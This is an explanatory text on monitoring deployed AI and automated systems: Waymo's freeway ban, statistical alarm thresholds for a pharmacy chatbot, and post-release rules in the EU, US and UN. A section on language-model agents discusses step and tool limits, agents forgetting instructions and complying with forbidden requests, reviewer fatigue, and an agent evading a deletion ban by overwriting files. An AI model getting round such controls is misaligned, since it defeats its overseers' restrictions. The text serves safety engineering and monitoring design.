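During the freeway ban, Waymo was still reporting 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. That figure is compatible with the ban because closed lanes make up very little of the driving. Suppose they account for 1 in 10,000 of the fleet's 271 million miles, or about 27,000 miles. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would average 0.006 serious-injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were 50 times as dangerous as human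 drivers there, they would average 0.3 and have a 75% chance of having none.

The overall record would look excellent either way, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events. A limit for a rare condition should therefore be based on failures that happen more often than collisions in that condition, such as the number of times cars enter a closed lane per closure. The people at risk also differ, since a car's good record on empty streets does little for road workers.

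### Limits for language-model agents

An agent that can change files or send payments needs limits on its tools as well as on the length of its sessions. Suppose the upper bound on a coding agent's harmful deletions exceeds the developer's ceiling after 200 steps. The agent may need up to 20 steps to finish an operation safely, so the restriction should begin at step 180. From then on, the agent might have to ask a person before it deletes anything, and after 300 steps it might have to save its work and stop. It needs a safe point at which to stop, because a half-finished change to a database can do more damage than ten further steps.

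A system that asks for approval too often can make its reviewers less careful. If a person receives 200 requests a day and 1 in 5,000 is harmful, a harmful one arrives about every 25 working days. By then the person may be approving everything out of habit. The developer can require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, and test the reviewers by planting harmful requests.

The exit threshold is usually the start of a new session with a fresh copy of the instructions. But many agents carry over a summary of their earlier work, and they do not recover instructions that the summary omits. The developer should therefore test sessions that start from such summaries before resetting the step count to zero.

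There is little evidence for setting the limit at any particular number of steps. OpenAI found that its models remember instructions less well in long runs, which suggests that the failure rate rises with the number of steps but doesn't show where to set the limit. Steps also vary widely, from reading one line to rewriting a program, and the failure rate may rise differently in a new model version. The developer can measure how it rises by inserting, at random points in test sessions, a request that the original instructions forbid, and counting how often the agent complies.

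Step limits are popular because software can count steps exactly, while nobody can reliably measure whether an agent has lost track of its task. Asking the agent is a weak check, because the model that forgot an instruction would be reporting on its own memory. Limits on tools depend less on detecting problems. If the operating system denies an agent permission to delete files, the agent's tendency to delete them hardly matters unless it can get the same result another way, such as by overwriting them.

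## Setting alarm thresholds for failure rates in the field

Failures can rise while every condition stays within its operating limit, for example after a faulty update, so a developer also needs an alarm threshold, a number of field failures beyond which it re-examines the safety claim. Lowering the threshold helps the developer find real problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a month. At the claim's limit of 1 error per 10,000, the chain expects two errors a month, but chance makes the count vary. If errors are independent and m are expected, the probability of exactly k is

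e^(−m) · m^k / k!

Adding these probabilities for every count at or above a threshold gives how often the alarm sounds. In the table, the rate triples from two to six errors a month.

| Alarm at | Months with a false alarm | Average time between false alarms | Months in which the alarm catches a tripled rate | Average time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 errors | 14% | 7 months | 85% | 1.2 months |
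| 5 errors | 5.3% | 19 months | 71% | 1.4 months |
| 6 errors | 1.7% | 5 years | 55% | 1.8 months |
| 7 errors | 0.5% | 18 years | 39% | 2.5 months |
| 8 errors | 0.1% | 76 years | 26% | 3.9 months |

If the failure rate triples, customers receive, on average, about 15 wrong answers before an alarm set at seven goes off, and about eight before an alarm set at five does. If a false alarm takes a pharmacist one day of reading transcripts to check, the chain should choose five. If every alarm shuts the service down, seven may be better.

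An alarm that rarely goes off can still be false. If the failure rate triples in 1 month out of 100, only about half of the alarms set off at a threshold of seven failures a month are real. A month without an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, because a doubled failure rate would set off the alarm in only 11% of months.

### Counts in a fixed window

The monthly count is the simplest method, and its settings are the window length and the threshold. A quarterly count with the threshold at 13 errors would give a false alarm about once in 28 years and catch a tripled rate in 91% of quarters. But it can't sound an alarm until the quarter ends, so it takes an average of 3.3 months to catch a tripled rate, compared with 2.5 for the monthly count. It catches a doubled rate sooner than the monthly count does, in an average of 7 months instead of 9.

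Counting errors by calendar month can also split a cluster. Four errors in the last week of May and four in the first week of June may leave both months below the threshold of seven. Checking every 30-day stretch avoids this, but it makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to be higher.

The method assumes that the expected count is right and that failures are independent. OpenAI found that failure rates within one language-model deployment can vary from week to week. If the chatbot's true rate alternates between one and three errors a month, the average is still two, but an alarm threshold of seven produces almost four times as many false alarms. An analyst also has to merge duplicate reports before counting, because several federal crash reports may describe the same incident, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* points out.

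### Cumulative sums

A fixed window forgets everything when it closes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running score S of how far the counts have exceeded an allowance:

new S = max(0, old S + failures this month − k)

The alarm sounds when the score S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k lies between the expected count and the count that the developer wants to detect. For an expected count of two errors a month and a doubled rate of four, the best k in theory is 2.9, so the chain could use k = 3 and h = 5. Monthly counts of 3, 5, 4 and 6 would then give scores of 0, 2, 3 and 6 and set off the alarm, although no single month reached seven.

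| | Alarm at 7 in a month | CUSUM with k = 3, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 18 years | 16 years |
| Average time to catch a doubled rate | 9.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Average time to catch a tripled rate | 2.5 months | 2.3 months |

The CUSUM has slightly more false alarms, but it detects a doubled rate almost four months sooner. It is not much faster for larger rises, which usually show up in a single month. It relies on the same assumptions as the fixed window, and the developer also has to adjust k when exposure changes. If the chatbot's traffic doubles and k stays at 3, the score will climb even though the error rate is the same.

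### Sequential probability ratio tests

After releasing a new version, the chain may want a verdict as soon as the data allow one. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two specified rates, here 1 and 3 errors per 10,000 conversations. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the higher rate:

score = errors × ln 3 − 0.2 × (conversations / 1,000)

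Each error adds 1.1 to the score, and each thousand conversations subtract 0.2. The test ends with an alarm when the score reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and with an all-clear when it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing the higher rate. For α = 1% and β = 10%, these limits are about 4.5 and −2.3. Five errors in the first 4,000 conversations would cause an alarm, and 11,500 conversations without an error would clear the new version.

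The all-clear only means that the data favour 1 over 3 errors per 10,000. It says little about a rate of 2.

The test is a poor permanent monitor. If the chain ignores the lower limit and keeps adding to the score, the score will be around −22 after a year at the expected rate. If the rate then triples, the score will take about ten months to climb to 4.5. A CUSUM avoids this delay because its score never falls below zero.

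In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) raise the more general objection that Wald's test requires the tester to know the probability distribution of the data under both rates. This requirement is reasonable for independent counts of rare errors, but much less so for a score such as the accuracy of a medical model whose patients keep changing.

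### Confidence sequences

A developer with a live dashboard may check it every day, but an ordinary confidence bound doesn't account for repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of up to 1,000 observations and calculated an ordinary lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong at that rate when they checked each sequence once, but when they checked repeatedly as data arrived, the share of sequences with at least one wrong bound soon passed 10%.

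A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however often anyone looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas use one in the following alarm rule:

alarm when (lower bound on field failure rate) > (upper bound on test failure rate) + tolerance

The developer chooses the tolerance and the error probability of each bound. If each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. By comparison, the monthly alarm at seven has a 5% chance of a false alarm in its first year alone. The rule can also use a relative tolerance, such as a 20% rise, or a fixed limit.

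The method allows conditions to drift in any way, but it assumes that cases are independent, that the measured loss has a known maximum, and that someone eventually finds out which outputs were failures. In one simulation, the researchers estimated the original error rate from 1,000 cases, which gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the field error rate had to exceed the original estimate by about 7.5 points to raise an alarm.

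Such margins are far too wide for rare failures. After 30,000 conversations without an error, Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest general-purpose bound, gives an upper bound of 78 errors per 10,000 conversations at 97.5% confidence, while an exact calculation gives 1.2. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that tighten when the losses vary little. For counts of rare errors, the chain can also use Wald's score with an upper limit of ln 20, or 3.0, and no lower limit. If the true rate never exceeds 1 per 10,000, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that limit. Three errors in the first 1,400 conversations would be enough to reach it.

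For drifting conditions, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average failure rate since monitoring began, so a recent rise may barely change the average after a long good record. If the rate triples after 12 months at 1 error per 10,000, the average takes another 12 months to reach 2 per 10,000. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test detects a rise. But with a 5% error probability per test, this guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 steps apart on average, which is less than three weeks if each step is a day. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a detector for such changes and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in loss.

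### Monitoring with few checked cases

These alarms need people to judge outputs, which is slow and expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small sample that people have checked with a large one that only an automated grader has seen. In the simplest version,

estimated rate = grader's rate on the unchecked sample + (people's rate − grader's rate on the checked sample)

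Suppose the pharmacy chain tracks incomplete answers, which are much more common than dosing errors. The grader marks 8% of 50,000 unchecked conversations as incomplete. Of another 1,000 conversations, the grader marks 7.5% as incomplete and the pharmacists mark 5%. The estimated rate of incomplete answers is 8% + 5% − 7.5%, or 5.5%.

The alarm rule is Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with bounds built from this estimate. Another setting controls how much weight the grader gets, and the developer may adjust it using only past data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit on false alarms holds however bad the grader is, because the checked sample corrects the grader's bias. They also report that detection was faster than with checked cases alone in tests that included a language model judged by another model.

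The grader helps more when its judgments match people's more closely. If the grader and the pharmacists disagree on 35 of the 1,000 checked conversations, the standard error falls only from 0.69 to 0.60 percentage points. The method also works poorly for rare failures. At 1 error per 10,000 conversations, a checked sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no errors, so it is of little use for correcting the grader.

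Other methods need no checked cases. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods usually need many more samples and depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A change in conditions may weaken that match just when the developer relies on it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) addresses the related problem of models that keep adjusting themselves after release, so both the model and its inputs change.

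### Changed inputs and actual harm

An alarm on inputs can sound before anyone has judged any outputs, but a change in the input mix may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a program to read clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of 10 points, although it looked the mildest to people. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. An alarm that reacted to any change would have sounded for the harmless distortions too.

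Many companies measure input changes with the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. It divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's current share with its reference share:

PSI = sum over groups of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major one. These cut-offs have no connection to a safety target. In the fog example, fog rose from 1% to 5% of use and more than doubled the overall failure rate. The PSI is

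0.04 × ln(5/1) + (−0.04) × ln(95/99) = 0.066

which counts as little change. Now suppose the chatbot's share of morning conversations rises from 50% to 75%, and its error rate is the same all day. The PSI is 0.27, a "major" change that affects nobody's safety.

The index also depends on sample size. With ten groups and 100 records in each of the two samples, chance alone gives an average PSI of nearly 0.2.

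A better input alarm weights the laboratory failure rates by the current mix of inputs and goes off when the predicted overall rate passes the limit. For the pharmacy chain, as calculated earlier, that happens once about 3.2% of dosing questions come after 70 messages, up from 1% in the pilot. At 2,000 dosing questions a month, the number of such questions would rise from about 20 to 64, which is easy to notice, while the expected number of errors would rise only from 1.3 to 2.0. This alarm assumes that the failure rate within each stratum has stayed the same, so the chain still has to count errors.

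### Alarms for each stratum

An overall alarm can miss a serious problem in one stratum, but separate alarms for each stratum create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the chain divides its conversations into 20 equally common topics, each with 0.1 expected errors a month. If each topic's alarm sounds at two errors, a given topic has a false alarm in only 0.5% of months, but at least one of the 20 has one in 9% of months. As with separate confidence bounds for each stratum, the Bonferroni correction addresses this multiple-testing problem by dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of alarms. Each topic then needs an alarm at three errors, and at least one of the 20 alarms sounds falsely in about 0.3% of months.

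If errors about children's doses become 30 times as common, the topic alarm catches this in 58% of months and the overall alarm, set at seven, in only 22%. If they triple, the topic alarm sounds in less than 0.5% of months. To detect rises of that size in a rare stratum, the chain needs regular tests with fresh questions. It can also give a larger share of the false-alarm allowance to topics where an error could kill someone.

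The threshold should also change with the current mix of conditions. Suppose a driverless fleet with the failure rates from the fog example drives a million hours a month. With 1% of those hours in fog, the expected number of failures is 1.49 a month, and an alarm set at six failures would sound falsely in 0.4% of months. With 5% in fog, the expected number is 3.45, and the same alarm would sound in 14% of months even though the cars are no worse. Raising the threshold to ten reduces this to 0.3%.

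An adjusted threshold only tests whether the system fails more often than its known failure rates predict. People in the foggy month still face more than twice the usual risk, so the developer also needs a fixed alarm set at the limit in the safety claim.

### Tying each alarm to the safety argument

A failure count tests only one line of an assurance case. The others need their own measures, which safety engineers call safety performance indicators. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use them to collect possible violations of their safety claims systematically. For the pharmacy's chatbot, they could look like this:

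| Line of the safety argument | Indicator | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The counted errors include the serious harms | Reports of harm that fit no listed kind of error | One report |
| Customers receive the tested configuration | Conversations handled by an unrecorded version | One conversation |
| The test conversations match real use | Error rate predicted from the current mix | Above 1 per 10,000 |
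| The two pharmacists notice the errors | Planted errors that they miss | 10 of 40 |
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Confirmed errors | CUSUM score of 5 |

If the pharmacists normally catch 90% of planted errors, an alarm set at ten or more misses out of 40 will go off by chance only 0.5% of the time. This alarm is important because careless reviewers would miss more errors, which would make the error count fall.

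Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses, record what tends to come before it. If two failures are expected each month and near misses are ten times as common, 20 near misses are expected. An alarm set at 33 near misses would then give a false alarm in 0.5% of months and detect a doubled rate in 88%, compared with 11% for an alarm based on failures.

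An alarm based on near misses works only if near misses and failures rise together. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for time to collision. But the records come from a study of human drivers. A driverless car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while it drives into a closed lane, so the distance indicator would have missed the failures that led to Waymo's cars being taken off the freeways.

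### After an alarm

Before launch, the developer should decide how it will respond to alarms, because nobody yet has a reason to explain one away. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes such precautionary measures in fleet monitoring. In one of its examples, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop, carried out by the fleet's cars.

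The investigation should start with the explanations that are easiest to check: duplicate reports, a new grader, missing exposure records or a different mix of conversations. Replaying recent conversations with the old and new versions can then show whether an update caused the failures. If further errors could cause serious harm, the chain should restrict the chatbot while it investigates, because waiting until it finds the cause would expose more customers to that harm.

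| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The error rate in fresh data is back to normal, and the errors have no common cause | Record the alarm and continue |
| Dangerous conditions have become more common | Restrict use in those conditions |
| The new version does worse than the old one on the same questions | Roll back to the old version |
| The rate has risen within a stratum for both versions | Restrict that stratum, because a rollback won't help |
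| Nobody finds the cause by the agreed deadline | Withdraw the claim, and limit the chatbot to uses that other evidence supports |

A lower count after the response doesn't prove that the response worked. If seven errors in one month were bad luck, the next month will probably have about two, whatever the chain does. A fix therefore needs its own test, on cases that the old version got wrong and on new cases of the same kind.

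The chain may also have to withdraw its claim even if no alarm has gone off. Suppose it has recorded 24 errors in 300,000 conversations since launch. The observed rate of 0.8 per 10,000 is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound of 1.13 is above it. The data therefore no longer support the claim that the chatbot stays within the limit, though they don't show that it exceeds the limit.

### What regulators require after release

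Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for monitoring them after release, and to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days after the provider learns of one, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act sets no failure rate at which a provider must take action. It originally scheduled the duties for most high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate rule requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

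In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI get updates approved in advance. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a maker describe the planned changes, the tests each must pass and the possible effects on patients. The maker proposes the pass marks, and the agency reviews them. A maker that follows an authorized plan doesn't need a new application for each update. If a change fails its tests, the maker shouldn't release it.

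Such a plan covers the maker's own changes. In the mammography case, an upgrade to a hospital's scanner multiplied the AI's recalls while the AI stayed the same, so only monitoring in the hospital could have caught the increase. Federal rules also require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. These reports record events but not the number of patients examined.

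The new UN rules on automated driving rely heavily on monitoring. Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But Sidley notes that the draft global rules contained no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, proposed guidance would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but wouldn't oblige them to take corrective action each time.

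The rules voted on in June 2026 have two versions, which take effect in different ways. One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The other version is a global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that signed the underlying agreement decides whether to adopt it. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027.

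The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March. Under the text on EUR-Lex, an authority that discovers major violations must withdraw the manufacturer's safety-management certificate unless the manufacturer addresses them immediately. The manufacturer may then lose its approval to sell the vehicle. The 2022 rules also gave an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for bringing such vehicles to market, but they let manufacturers use other measures.

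A target of one death per 10 million hours is too strict to serve as an alarm threshold. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would take more than a year to reach 10 million hours. Even at three times the target rate, it would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths in that time. A manufacturer therefore has to set its alarms on more frequent events and justify the thresholds in its safety case.
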